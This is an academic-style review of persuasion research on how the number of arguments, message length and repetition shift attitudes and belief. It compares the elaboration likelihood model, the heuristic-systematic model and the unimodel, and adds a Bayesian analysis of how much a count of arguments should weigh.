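# How the Number of Arguments and Their Repetition Affect Persuasion

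## Terms, measures and the question

Persuasion research, a branch of social psychology, studies how messages change people's opinions. Experimenters vary factors such as the number of arguments in a message and how often people encounter the same claim. Since the 1970s, they have found that both can change opinions, sometimes regardless of the arguments' quality. In this report, a claim is a single statement presented as true. An argument is a reason given for a conclusion, and it may contain several claims.

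Suppose a university must decide whether to require its final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. One debater gives a judge three arguments against the exam, and another gives nine in favour. The judge has time to check perhaps four of the twelve. If the nine are sound and independent of one another, their number is a good reason to favour the exam. If the debater padded three decent arguments with six poor ones, the number reflects only the debater's effort. The two cases look much alike to a judge who cannot check every argument. How do the six extra arguments affect the judge's opinion, and why?

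### Four ways of saying more

The debater who supports the exam can say more without adding a single argument, so it helps to keep several things apart.

Adding a new argument is the simplest case. After arguing that the exam raises grades, the debater adds that graduates who took it earn higher starting salaries. This gives the judge another reason to weigh, whether good or bad.

The debater can also use more words for the same arguments, for example by describing at length the study behind the claim about grades. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggested that people may learn a rule that "length implies strength", because in their experience compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed. They cited an experiment in which nine arguments won more agreement than three. But nine arguments ordinarily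 take more words than three, so an experimenter must hold either the number of arguments or the length of the message constant to tell which persuaded the audience. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, wrote messages of equal length with eight arguments each, and varied how good the arguments were.

Plain repetition means making the same claim again, as when the debater states three times that the exam raises grades. Repetition alone supplies no new evidence, as Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) point out in *The Trajectory of Truth*, so any gain in belief needs some other explanation. Debaters usually reword their claims, but most experiments repeat a statement word for word. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) catalogued 181 studies, of which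 148 used exact repetition and only eight used reworded repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable difference between the two kinds, but it had only 16 results for reworded statements, against 350 for exact ones.

Rewording also makes it harder to tell a repeated claim from a new argument. When Petty and colleagues asked students to write down the arguments they remembered, two scorers had to decide which statements were versions of the same argument, and a third settled their disagreements. A judge listening to a fast debater has no other scorers to consult and may count one argument twice.

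Finally, the debater can bring in more speakers, so that a dean, a graduate and an employer each state that the exam raises grades. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes a rule of thumb that would make this persuasive: "if other people believe it, then it's probably true". He argues that the rule is reasonable in some circumstances, because other people may have thought about the matter more than the judge has. This defence is weaker if all three speakers base their claim on the same pamphlet.

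### How experimenters measure persuasion

Most experiments on the number of arguments use attitude scales. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of someone or something, and persuasion as a change in that evaluation after the person encounters a message. In the 1981 exam study, students rated comprehensive exams on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and foolish to wise, and marked on an eleven-point scale how much they agreed with the proposal. The experimenters converted both measures to standard scores, which give each answer's distance from the overall mean in standard deviations, and averaged them. The students believed they were judging recordings for broadcast quality, and the experimenters told them they were asking for personal opinions because these might affect those judgments.

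A difference between two groups on such a scale does not show that either message persuaded anyone. Petty and colleagues therefore asked 18 students who had heard no message the same questions, and their average answer fell in the middle of the range for the experimental groups. Part of the spread may have come from messages that lowered agreement, although none of those drops was statistically reliable. The comparison with no message matters for the debater with nine arguments, who might in principle have done better to stop at three.

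Experiments on repetition usually ask participants to rate the truth of single claims. Participants first read or hear a set of statements, typically trivia that few people would know to be true or false. Later they rate the truth of a set that mixes those statements with new ones, and the experimenter subtracts the average rating of the new statements from that of the repeated ones. Some experiments instead compare ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. In their map of the field, Henderson and colleagues counted 19 truth measures, from a choice between true and false to a scale of 1 to 100. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the repetition effect between response formats.

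Truth ratings and attitude scales measure different things. A person may become more convinced that an exam raises grades and still oppose the exam because of its cost. Much of the evidence on repetition concerns belief in isolated claims, while much of the evidence on the number of arguments concerns attitudes to whole proposals, so applying a finding from one to the other requires a further inference.

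Thought-listing is used to study how people reach their judgement of a message. Participants write down whatever went through their minds during the message, either as it runs or afterwards. Coders then mark each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neither, and the balance summarises the person's reaction. The list also indicates elaboration, or how far a person thinks through the content of the arguments. Lindenberger (2025), a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, contrasts thought-listing, as an objective measure of elaboration, with rating scales on which people report how much they believe they thought. Neither method observes thinking directly. If a repeated claim simply feels right, the listener may have no thought about it to write down.

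Memory is a poor substitute for either. In the 1981 study, the number of arguments students could recall was almost unrelated to how far they agreed, with correlations of .05 for the strong message and −.09 for the weak one.

### Strong arguments, weak arguments and involvement

Experimenters need arguments of known quality to learn whether people respond to the quality of arguments or merely to their number. They usually run a pretest, in which a separate group of people thinks about candidate arguments and lists its thoughts. Arguments that provoke mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong message, and those that provoke mostly unfavourable thoughts go into the weak one.

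The exam materials illustrate the difference between strong and weak arguments. One strong argument, reproduced in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), was that grades at Duke University rose by 31 per cent after it introduced the exam, compared with 8 per cent at similar universities without one. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had been required to take such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Listeners in the 1981 study rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 and the weak ones at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 11. Experimenters can write arguments this good partly because they are free to make up the evidence, as Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge.

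"Strong" in this literature therefore means that an argument provoked favourable thoughts in a pretest, not that it is valid. O'Keefe objects that defining quality by its effects risks circular reasoning. The label may also cover more than one property. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated how likely the exam was to bring about a result from how desirable that result would be, and concluded that the standard materials mix the two. Still, the labels do not seem arbitrary. For the 2002 study, two judges assessed the eighteen standard exam arguments against a checklist of critical questions, such as whether an effect had other plausible explanations. About 90 per cent of the answers were favourable for the strong arguments, compared with 71 per cent for the weak ones.

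Experimenters also need a way to make people think more or less about what they hear. The most common way is to vary involvement, meaning how much the issue or the judgment matters to the person judging. This changes the listener's reason to pay attention without requiring any change to the message. Petty and colleagues told half their students that the exam might come in the following year, and the other half that it might come in ten years, long after they had left. In the 2002 study, the Dutch experimenters placed a similar exam either at the participants' own university in the next year or at a different university about a decade later.

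Involvement affects people's motivation to think about arguments, but thinking also requires ability. O'Keefe lists distraction and lack of prior knowledge among the things that reduce a person's ability to follow arguments. To distract listeners, experimenters have played static over a recording or made them watch a bank of flashing lights. The judge with twelve arguments and time for only four may care a great deal about the outcome and still, like the distracted listener, be unable to think them all through. An experiment that varies only involvement does not reproduce this limit on ability. Results with involvement are also not entirely consistent. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes earlier tests of whether personal stakes lead to unbiased thinking as "somewhat unstable".

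### Effect size

One study uses an eleven-point scale and another uses a choice between true and false, so researchers compare results by effect size. The common measure, *d*, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean.

The replication study *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* supplies convenient numbers. Its participants gave new trivia statements an average truth rating of 2.80, with a standard deviation of 0.85, and repeated ones 2.95, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The two standard deviations combine to about 0.92, so

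*d* = (2.95 − 2.80) / 0.92 ≈ 0.16.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.16 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The study reports 0.26 for the same data, which is also correct but is a different measure, *d*<sub>z</sub>. It divides the difference in ratings by the spread of participants' individual changes from new to repeated statements, which is smaller than the spread between participants. Because the denominators differ, a *d* from one study can't be compared directly with a *d*<sub>z</sub> from another.

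Reviews often report *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. Ye and colleagues found a *g* of 0.37 for repetition across 182 studies, or about 60 times in 100 by the same calculation. They estimated 136 of the 366 standard deviations because the original studies had not reported them, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. Even a small effect can decide a close debate, because it can be enough to sway an undecided judge.

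### Four views and what would separate them

Researchers have explained the influence of number and repetition in four main ways.

- **Number as a shortcut:** a judge who is not thinking hard takes a large number of arguments as a sign that the position is right, as the elaboration likelihood model (Petty and Cacioppo's theory that arguments matter more, and surface features less, as elaboration rises) would lead one to expect.
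- **Number as evidence:** more arguments, or more people who accept a claim, can be a real reason to believe it, and the judge treats them as one.
- **Weak arguments as a drag on the average:** the judge's opinion follows the average strength of the case, so a weak argument dilutes the strong ones.
- **Repetition as familiarity:** a repeated claim becomes easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth, which produces the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones.

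These views can all be right about different ways of saying more. They conflict when they predict different results from the same change to a message. In their simplest forms, they make the following predictions.

| View | Weak argument added, judge thinking little | Weak argument added, judge thinking hard | Same claim repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number as a shortcut | Gain | No gain, perhaps a loss | Gain only if it passes for another argument |
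| Number as evidence | Gain, if the judge trusts the count | Small gain or none | Gain only if it seems to have a separate source |
| Weak arguments as a drag | Loss, if the judge registers the weakness | Loss | No change |
| Repetition as familiarity | No change | No change | Gain |

An experiment that varies only the number of arguments cannot show whether people weighed the arguments or just noticed how many there were. Chaiken (1980) compared messages with two and six arguments and found that the number mattered more when involvement was high, which suggests that people were weighing the content. Petty and colleagues replied that a listener could be persuaded by noticing that six arguments is a lot, without thinking about any of them. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment has to vary both the number and the quality of the arguments.

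An argument bad enough to provoke objections could hurt a case on almost any theory, so testing the averaging view requires an argument that is mildly good, one that would win a little agreement by itself. Attaching it to three excellent arguments should help the case if judges add up what they hear, but hurt it if they average.

Familiarity differs from the other explanations when the same speaker repeats a claim in the same words and the person judging it knows this. The repetition adds no new argument or source, so a rise in belief would be hard to explain by the number of arguments or by the evidence.

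Shortcut and evidence are the hardest pair to separate, because a judge who sides with the longer list may be treating the number of arguments as either one. Careful thought should weaken a shortcut, but a judge with good grounds to trust the count could think hard and still trust it. What the judge knows about the debater should also matter. If nine arguments are hard to find, their number gives some information about the exam. But a debater who could as easily have produced ninety for either side makes the number almost uninformative, and a judge who treats it as evidence should stop being swayed by it on learning this.

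## The view that people count arguments when they do not weigh them

Most people don't have time to check every argument they hear, but they can see at a glance whether a case has three arguments or nine. If longer lists usually come from people with better cases, someone who sides with the longer list will often be right with very little effort. On this view, the number of arguments is a peripheral cue, something that changes people's attitudes without their scrutinizing the content. Petty and Cacioppo developed the idea most fully in their elaboration likelihood model (ELM).

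### The elaboration likelihood model

By the late 1970s, persuasion researchers had collected many conflicting results. Expert speakers, for example, persuaded audiences in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally reduced agreement. Petty and Cacioppo suspected that the same feature of a message could work through different mental processes, depending on how much the audience was thinking. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* sets out their theory in seven postulates.

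They assume that people want their attitudes to be correct, at least by their own standards, but vary in how much work they can or will do to form correct ones. Their example is a message from the US Treasury Secretary in favour of a tax increase. One listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes under the new system. Another supports the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he rejects every tax increase. The second listener is not necessarily foolish, because people receive far more messages than they could ever examine.

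A person needs both motivation and ability to examine a message. The motivation can come from a personal stake, a sense of responsibility for the outcome, or enjoyment of thinking. If a judge wants to reach the right decision but cannot assess the arguments, Petty and Cacioppo expect the judge to rely on cues. Their diagram of the model includes the number of arguments among the cues. It places repetition among the influences on ability, presumably because hearing a message again gives a person another chance to follow it.

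When people are both motivated and able to think about the arguments, the result depends on their thoughts. Their attitude moves towards the speaker's position if their thoughts are mostly favourable and they retain them, and away from it if their thoughts are mostly unfavourable. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. When motivation or ability is missing, a cue may shift people's attitude by what they call the peripheral route, and without a cue people keep their original attitude. In the diagram, cues can also affect people who have thought about the arguments but have no clear balance of favourable or unfavourable thoughts. Even a careful judge might therefore rely on the number of arguments in a close debate.

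These two routes are the ends of a continuum, which runs from no thought about the arguments to full scrutiny of every one. The most relevant postulate here is that cues become relatively more important as scrutiny falls. A judge who checks four arguments out of twelve is between the two ends, and may respond both to the quality of those four and to the fact that there were twelve.

A person can think hard and still be on the peripheral route. Suppose a listener notices that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, and concludes that he must be sincere. This takes some reasoning, but none of it concerns the merits of the proposal. Petty and Cacioppo compare people who rely on cues to a student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice test, and who guesses by remembering that "a" is seldom the right answer or that the last two answers were both "c". These rules require knowledge of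 tests in general but not of the subject. Similarly, a judge who prefers nine arguments to three is using what they know about arguments in general rather than anything about comprehensive exams.

The central route does not guarantee a good judgment either. A well-prepared student can reason badly, and a listener with firm views may spend the whole message thinking of ways to defend those views. Petty and Cacioppo define elaboration as relating a message to what one already knows, and they acknowledge that prior opinions can bias this process.

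In the ELM, a single feature of a message can affect attitudes in three ways: as a cue, as an argument, or by changing how much people think and in which direction. The number of arguments could work in all three ways. It is a cue for people who are barely listening. People who listen closely have more to think about with nine arguments than with three, which helps the speaker if the arguments are good and hurts if they are bad. The number might also serve as an argument, because Petty and Cacioppo define arguments as information relevant to a person's own view of the merits. Someone who believes that good policies usually have many reasons in their favour could treat the number as such information. In that case, it is hard to say how the ELM differs from the view that number is evidence.

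This flexibility makes the theory difficult to refute, because one of the three roles can explain the result afterwards whether extra arguments raise agreement, lower it or leave it unchanged. The ELM makes firm predictions about the effect of the number of arguments only if the experimenter controls in advance how good the arguments are and how much people are likely to think about them.

### How long the agreement lasts

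Petty and Cacioppo's final postulate is that attitudes people form by thinking about arguments last longer than attitudes based on cues, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing arguments. The ELM grew out of their attempts to explain why some changes of attitude persist while others fade. Someone who has thought through an argument has linked it to other things they know, and that knowledge may continue to support the new opinion after they have forgotten the speaker's words. People have much less to draw on when the other side replies if they noticed only that the speaker gave nine arguments.

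*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) tested a similar hypothesis. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from semesters to trimesters. He gave either two or six arguments. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or criticized them as irresponsible and immature. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. Those expecting the same topic had a reason to read closely.

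About ten days later an experimenter telephoned the students, pretended to be conducting a campus opinion survey and asked for their views again. Chaiken had predicted that opinions people adopted because of what the speaker said would last longer than opinions they adopted because of who the speaker was, since people would have more thoughts supporting the first kind. The follow-up calls supported her prediction.

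This is only indirect evidence about the number of arguments. The cue in Chaiken's experiment was the administrator's likability, and the number of arguments affected only the students who were reading closely, so she could not test whether agreement based on mere counting lasts. How long an opinion lasts also matters less in some settings than in others. A judge who must decide at the end of a debate may side with the longer list of arguments and lose confidence in it only after deciding.

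### Three arguments or nine

Chaiken varied the number of arguments but did not compare strong arguments with weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied both number and strength in *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality*. In one of their two experiments, each student read either three or nine arguments in favour of comprehensive exams for final-year students. Each student's arguments were either all strong or all weak. The proposal had high personal relevance for half the students and low relevance for the other half.

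Weak arguments make it possible to tell counting from weighing. If people always weigh what they read, six additional weak arguments should not help a case, even when the reader has little at stake. If people always count, nine arguments should persuade more than three in every comparison. Petty and Cacioppo predicted that students with low involvement would count the arguments and students with high involvement would weigh them, and the results matched this prediction.

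| Involvement | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More agreement | More agreement |
| High | More agreement | Less agreement |

Adding more weak arguments raised agreement among students with little stake in the issue but lowered it among the more involved students, although both groups read the same arguments. This is hard to explain by saying the weak arguments were better than they looked, because the involved students reacted against them. A simple liking for longer messages can't explain it either, because the longer weak message did worse among those students. The groups appear to have responded differently because the involved students read more closely. An article from the Rotman School of Management, by researchers who later ran their own studies of argument number, attributes the low-involvement result to "a simple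 more-is-better heuristic".

A similar trade-off between cues and arguments appears when the cue is something other than the number of arguments. In their 1981 study of the same exam proposal, Petty and colleagues varied both the expertise of the source and the quality of the arguments. Argument quality had more influence on students who expected the exam to affect them, and the source's expertise had more influence on students who did not. This supports the ELM's general postulate. The evidence for the specific finding about number is more mixed. Six arguments persuaded Chaiken's less involved readers no more than two did, and *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports no overall advantage for nine arguments over three.

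### Weak arguments on top of strong ones

Messages outside the laboratory rarely contain only strong or only weak arguments. In the other 1984 experiment, on a rise in tuition, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three strong arguments, three weak arguments, or all six together. Because the longest message combined the other two, they could see what happened when weak arguments were added to strong ones. The debater who pads three decent arguments for the exam with six poor ones is in a similar position.

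Students for whom the tuition rise had little relevance agreed more after reading all six arguments than after reading either set of three. Surprisingly, adding the three weak arguments to the three strong ones made these students more persuaded. For students to whom the tuition rise mattered, the six arguments were no more persuasive than the three strong ones alone.

Adding weak arguments had no clear benefit among the more involved students, but it is unclear how they combined the arguments. They may have given the weak arguments no weight, or they may have objected to them but been slightly impressed by the longer list, so that the two reactions cancelled out. If they had averaged the strength of the arguments, their agreement should have fallen, much as it did in the experiments in *The paradox of argument strength*, where clearly weak arguments reduced the effect of a strong one.

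The less involved students could also have produced these results without counting. A student who is reading casually may still read all nine arguments, accept each at face value and become slightly more favourable each time. Such a student would respond to weak arguments about as readily as to strong ones, and would agree more with nine than with three, without noticing how many there were. Counting would produce the same results in both experiments.

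The students may also have responded to the length of the message. An experimenter can test this by making a message longer while keeping its arguments the same.

### The same arguments in more words

Wood and colleagues studied people's ability to evaluate arguments, whereas the 1984 experiments had concerned motivation. In a first session, 120 psychology students in Milwaukee had two minutes to list what they believed to be true about preserving the environment, and another two minutes to list occasions on which they had acted on the issue. The experimenters added up the items and divided the students into groups with fewer than four, four to six, and more than six. Students who could recall few facts or experiences would presumably find it harder to evaluate arguments on the subject.

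One or two weeks later the students returned and read an interview with a biology graduate student who was "not very strongly in favor of preservation". He always gave three arguments. In the strong version, for instance, he argued that environmental regulation slows economic growth and raises unemployment, and his evidence came from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. In the weak version he argued that there was little point in preserving the environment for future generations because a nuclear war would destroy most life on the planet. Here his sources included a friend's father who was on the board of a car company.

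Each argument came in a long form of about 160 words and a short form of about half that. The long form was wordier and more detailed but gave essentially the same information. In a pretest, students rated the two forms as similar in strength and equally easy to understand.

The table shows the students' average opinions after the interview, adjusted for their earlier opinions. The scale runs from 1, very favourable to preservation, to 15, very unfavourable, so a higher number means the speaker was more persuasive. Before the interview the average was 2.18.

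| Knowledge of the topic | Strong, short | Strong, long | Weak, short | Weak, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.59 | 4.92 | 4.21 | 5.86 |
| Medium | 4.08 | 4.65 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| High | 3.95 | 4.01 | 2.76 | 2.93 |

Among students with little knowledge, the additional words moved opinion by 1.33 points when the arguments were strong and 1.65 points when they were weak, and the combined effect was statistically significant. Among the most knowledgeable students, the differences were only 0.06 and 0.17 points. These students responded to the quality of the arguments instead, and strong arguments moved them about a point further than weak ones. The highest figure in the table was for the long, weak message among the students who knew least, but their apparent preference for weak arguments could easily be due to chance.

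The speaker in Wood and colleagues' experiment gave three arguments every time, so the less knowledgeable students cannot have been responding to the number of arguments or accepting extra ones at face value. The experiment complements those of 1984 by showing that length alone can make a message more persuasive, although students who could not evaluate the added detail may have been impressed by it.

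The thoughts that students wrote down afterwards also fit this view. The experimenters separated comments on particular arguments, such as doubts about the unemployment claim, from comments on the message as a whole, such as "He talked a lot". Students with more knowledge commented more on particular arguments, while those with the least knowledge tended to comment more on the message as a whole, as one would expect if they were judging it by its general appearance.

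The students with little knowledge could still tell strong messages from weak ones. On a 15-point index of how strong, convincing, fair and well thought out the message was, they gave the strong versions about 10.5 and the weak versions about 6.4, yet they did not agree more with the strong ones. Petty and colleagues had found something similar in 1981, when students who appeared to be using simple rules recognised the better arguments but were no more persuaded by them. Wood and colleagues suggest that their students recognised strong arguments by surface features, such as statistics and reputable sources, and did not trust these impressions enough to act on them. Asking judges to rate the quality of arguments may therefore not show whether quality affects their verdicts, because they may rate it accurately and still not act on it.

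The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that knowledge protects people from the effect of length. Establishing this requires a reliable difference between the groups in the size of the effect, not just a significant effect in one group and none in another. The overall test of that difference was not significant. Each cell of the table contains only 8 to 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but it could also have produced an apparent one by chance.

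The students with high scores may also have been more committed to protecting the environment. The score included past actions as well as beliefs, and the actions predicted opinion change better than the beliefs did. Someone who can list several things they have done for the environment is probably committed to the cause. In a pretest, students who listed more items also rated the topic as more involving, with a correlation of .51. Wood and colleagues checked whether high scores merely reflected a general trait, and found that knowledge of an unrelated topic did not predict opinion change about the environment. But that check can't separate knowledge of the environment from commitment to it.

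### Where the rule comes from

Wood and colleagues explain their results with the heuristic-systematic model, which Chaiken proposed around the time Petty and Cacioppo were developing the ELM. In systematic processing, a person assesses whether the arguments support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, the person applies a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts can usually be believed or that people generally agree with people they like.

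Simple rules save effort, but people who rely on them too heavily will accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently after a closer reading. Chaiken therefore expects people to use rules when saving effort matters more to them than being right, and to read closely when being right matters more. Jurors are one of her examples of people with a reason to read closely, because their opinions have serious consequences for someone else.

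Chaiken's 1980 paper dealt mainly with rules about speakers. She later extended the idea to features of the message, including the rule that length implies strength. Her concept of a heuristic is narrower than the ELM's peripheral route, which also covers processes that involve no rule, as when pleasant theme music makes a political candidate more likeable. She also proposed that people can apply rules and examine arguments at the same time. Wood and colleagues' results fit this proposal. Students rated the speaker as more expert when his message was long, and this did not depend reliably on how much they knew. The more knowledgeable students apparently noticed the length but gave it little weight once they had assessed the arguments.

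People who use a rule about length may also use other rules, such as agreeing with speakers they like. In a second experiment, Chaiken compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with a single argument from a likable one. Readers with little involvement were considerably more persuaded by the single argument, so if they had a rule in favour of longer messages, their liking for the speaker outweighed it. Readers with high involvement were slightly more persuaded by the five arguments.

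If people apply a stored rule, bringing the rule to mind should make them use it more. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes earlier research in which people with little involvement in a topic relied more on the rule "length implies strength" when it was made more accessible. This is hard to explain if uninvolved people merely read each argument uncritically, because a reminder about length would not change the arguments.

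The ratings in Wood and colleagues' own study fit the rule less well. If students infer strength from length, they should rate a longer message as stronger, but length had no reliable effect on their ratings of the message. It did affect their ratings of the speaker. They may have reasoned that someone with so much to say must know the subject, and agreed because they trusted him. The rule would then be closer to "length implies expertise", and it should lose its force when people already know how expert the speaker is.

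If people learned either version of the rule from experience, the length of a case and the number of its arguments may well carry some information about its quality. Someone who cannot check nine arguments has a reason to use that information, so relying on this shortcut is not necessarily a mistake.

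## The view that more arguments and repetitions are evidence

If better cases tend to contain more arguments, then someone who gives weight to the number of arguments is using evidence, much as a doctor grows more confident of a diagnosis with each new symptom. This view makes two claims, and a person could accept either without the other. The first is psychological, that people treat the number of arguments as they treat other evidence. The second is about inference, that they are sometimes right to do so.

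### One route instead of two

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, defend the psychological claim. They call their theory the unimodel because it replaces the ELM's two routes with a single process, in which people draw conclusions from whatever they consider relevant evidence. In their example, an environmental specialist named Dr Smith argues that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer, so governments should prohibit it. One listener already believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be illegal, so the argument persuades him. Another has no such belief but agrees because he thinks experts are usually right and Dr Smith is an expert. In the ELM, these listeners take different routes. Kruglanski and Thompson think both reasoned the same way, by combining a new fact with an if-then belief they already held.

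The number of arguments fits this pattern. The new fact is that the exam has nine arguments in its favour, and the if-then belief is that a policy with many arguments in its favour is probably good.

The unimodel must then explain why, across many experiments, involved people usually respond to arguments and uninvolved people to cues. Kruglanski and Thompson attribute this pattern to how experimenters present arguments and cues. In the 1981 exam study, for example, students read a short statement about the source's expertise and then had to follow eight developed arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 prominent experiments from the ELM and the heuristic-systematic model, including the 1984 experiments on argument number, where the cue required no reading. They judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in all 13. People with little motivation may use whatever evidence takes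 the least effort.

If this is right, a cue that takes work to understand should mainly influence people who are willing to do that work. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this on students at the University of Maryland, who read an educator's one-page résumé and then his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. The résumé presented him either as an expert, with a career in university curriculum studies, or as a non-expert, with a career in physical education for young children. Among students who thought the exams might come to their own university, agreement averaged 0.22 on a scale from −4 to 4 when the educator was an expert and −0.95 when he was not. Among students who thought the exams would affect only distant universities, his expertise made no reliable difference. This reverses the usual finding that expertise matters most to people with little at stake.

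Distraction had a similar effect in another of their experiments, in which some students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. When the source information filled a page, the expert was more persuasive than the non-expert only among students who weren't distracted. When it was a summary of about 50 words, distraction did not reliably change the effect of expertise.

A final experiment removed the expertise cue and used only arguments. The 174 students read two one-sentence arguments for the exam, followed by six longer ones, and the experimenters varied the strength of each set separately. The table gives the students' average agreement on the same scale.

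| Involvement | Brief arguments weak | Brief arguments strong | Long arguments weak | Long arguments strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.93 | 2.20 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| High | 1.12 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 1.94 |

The brief arguments mainly influenced the less involved students, as cues usually do. Because these arguments also came first, the experiment can't show whether their brevity or their position mattered more. Either way, the two sets of arguments differed in a way that researchers had associated with the difference between cues and arguments.

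### The reply from the ELM

Petty, Wheeler and Bizer (1999) replied in *Is There One Persuasion Process or More?* that the unimodel misdescribes the ELM, because the ELM defines a cue by the role it plays rather than by its content. Under this definition, a detailed résumé that influences only attentive readers is consistent with the ELM, because they can examine it as closely as an argument.

The thoughts that students listed in the résumé experiments allow both interpretations. Expertise worked mainly by changing their thoughts about the exam in general, including arguments they came up with themselves, rather than their thoughts about the letter's arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson say this falls outside the ELM's central route as researchers usually measure it, by thoughts about the arguments in the message. A defender of the ELM could say that people who come up with their own arguments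 about an exam are plainly elaborating.

In the 1984 study, nine weak arguments persuaded uninvolved students more than three did, but persuaded involved students less. This result is harder to explain with a single process. If uninvolved students were only weighing the arguments less carefully, the extra weak arguments should have hurt the case less among them, not helped it. Kruglanski and Thompson can answer that the uninvolved students used different evidence, the number of arguments. But then both theories describe the same students responding to the same information, and they disagree mostly about whether to call this one process or two.

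A more substantial disagreement is about influences that involve no inference, such as theme music that makes a candidate more likeable. Kruglanski and Thompson concede that their theory may be less general if persuasion sometimes works by mere association. Repetition could also persuade without inference, if a familiar claim feels true to people who have no belief about what repetition indicates.

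The unimodel also suggests an experiment on the number of arguments. Readers can see at once that a numbered list has nine items, but listeners would have to keep count of nine arguments scattered through an hour-long speech. If the number of arguments is evidence like any other, it should sway only the listeners who pay close attention to the speech.

None of this shows that more arguments or repetitions should persuade people. Whether they should is a question about probability. Kruglanski and Thompson define evidence as whatever a person believes to be relevant. They mention that a religious text may carry more weight with a devout reader than a faultless secular argument, and their theory treats both as evidence without ranking them.

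### How much nine arguments should count

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Suppose a judge begins at even odds, or 1 to 1, that the exam is a good policy. The likelihood ratio of an argument is the probability of finding such an argument if the policy is good, divided by the probability of finding it if the policy is bad. The judge then multiplies:

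new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is modest evidence, which moves the judge from 50 to 60 per cent. The ratios of independent arguments multiply, so three such arguments give 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and nine give 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1.

| What the judge hears | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The same argument nine times | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
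| Three independent arguments | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Nine independent arguments | 38 to 1 | 97% |

The judge in the last row should be far more confident than the judge in the third. In this calculation, even very weak independent arguments raise the odds if their likelihood ratio is above 1. Nine arguments with a ratio of 1.1 would together give odds of about 2.4 to 1. A poor argument should lower the odds only if it is more likely to be made when the policy is bad than when it is good, for instance because a debater with a better argument would have used it.

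Arguments are independent if, once the judge takes as given whether the policy is good or bad, finding one makes the others no more or less likely. This condition is hard to meet. Two seemingly separate claims, that the exam raises grades and that it raises salaries, are not independent if they come from the same survey, because a flaw in it would undermine both. If nine arguments come from only three surveys, and reusing a survey adds no information, they count as three arguments, and the judge should stop at 3.4 to 1. Most real cases fall somewhere between full independence and plain repetition, and a judge who knows only the number of arguments cannot tell where.

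### A speaker who wants to win

The nine arguments did not reach the judge by chance. The debater went looking for them, and would have done so whether the exam was a good policy or a bad one. Suppose that a skilled debater can find nine arguments for 95 per cent of good policies and for 90 per cent of bad ones. For a judge who learns only that the debater offered nine, the likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06,

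which moves an even chance to about 51 per cent. The figure of 38 to 1 came from treating every argument as an independent discovery. A judge who reads the arguments may still learn a great deal from them, for instance that the figures on grades come from a well-run trial, but learns next to nothing from their number.

Failing to find nine arguments would be more informative than finding them. On the same assumptions, the debater fails for 5 per cent of good policies and 10 per cent of bad ones, so the failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 50 per cent probability that the policy is good to 33 per cent. If judges reason this way, a debater has good reason to reach nine by any means available, and as more debaters do so, the number of arguments becomes weaker evidence that a policy is good.

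Selecting which arguments to present can mislead a judge even when every argument is sound and independent of the others. Suppose there are twenty considerations about the exam, nine for it and eleven against, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. Together they give odds of about 2.3 to 1 against the exam. But if a debater presents only the nine favourable ones, and nobody presents the other eleven, a judge who assumes there are no others will arrive at odds of 38 to 1 in favour.

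In a trial, each side has an advocate. Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974), in *The relation of cognitive and memorial processes to persuasion in a simulated jury trial*, varied how many arguments the prosecution and the defence presented. Participants' judgments tended to move towards the side with more arguments. A Bayesian juror would respond this way to independent arguments of similar strength, but so would a juror who merely counted them. Researchers on courtroom communication have also cited the study as a warning that too many arguments confuse jurors. Both may be true, since extra arguments can help only while jurors can still follow them.

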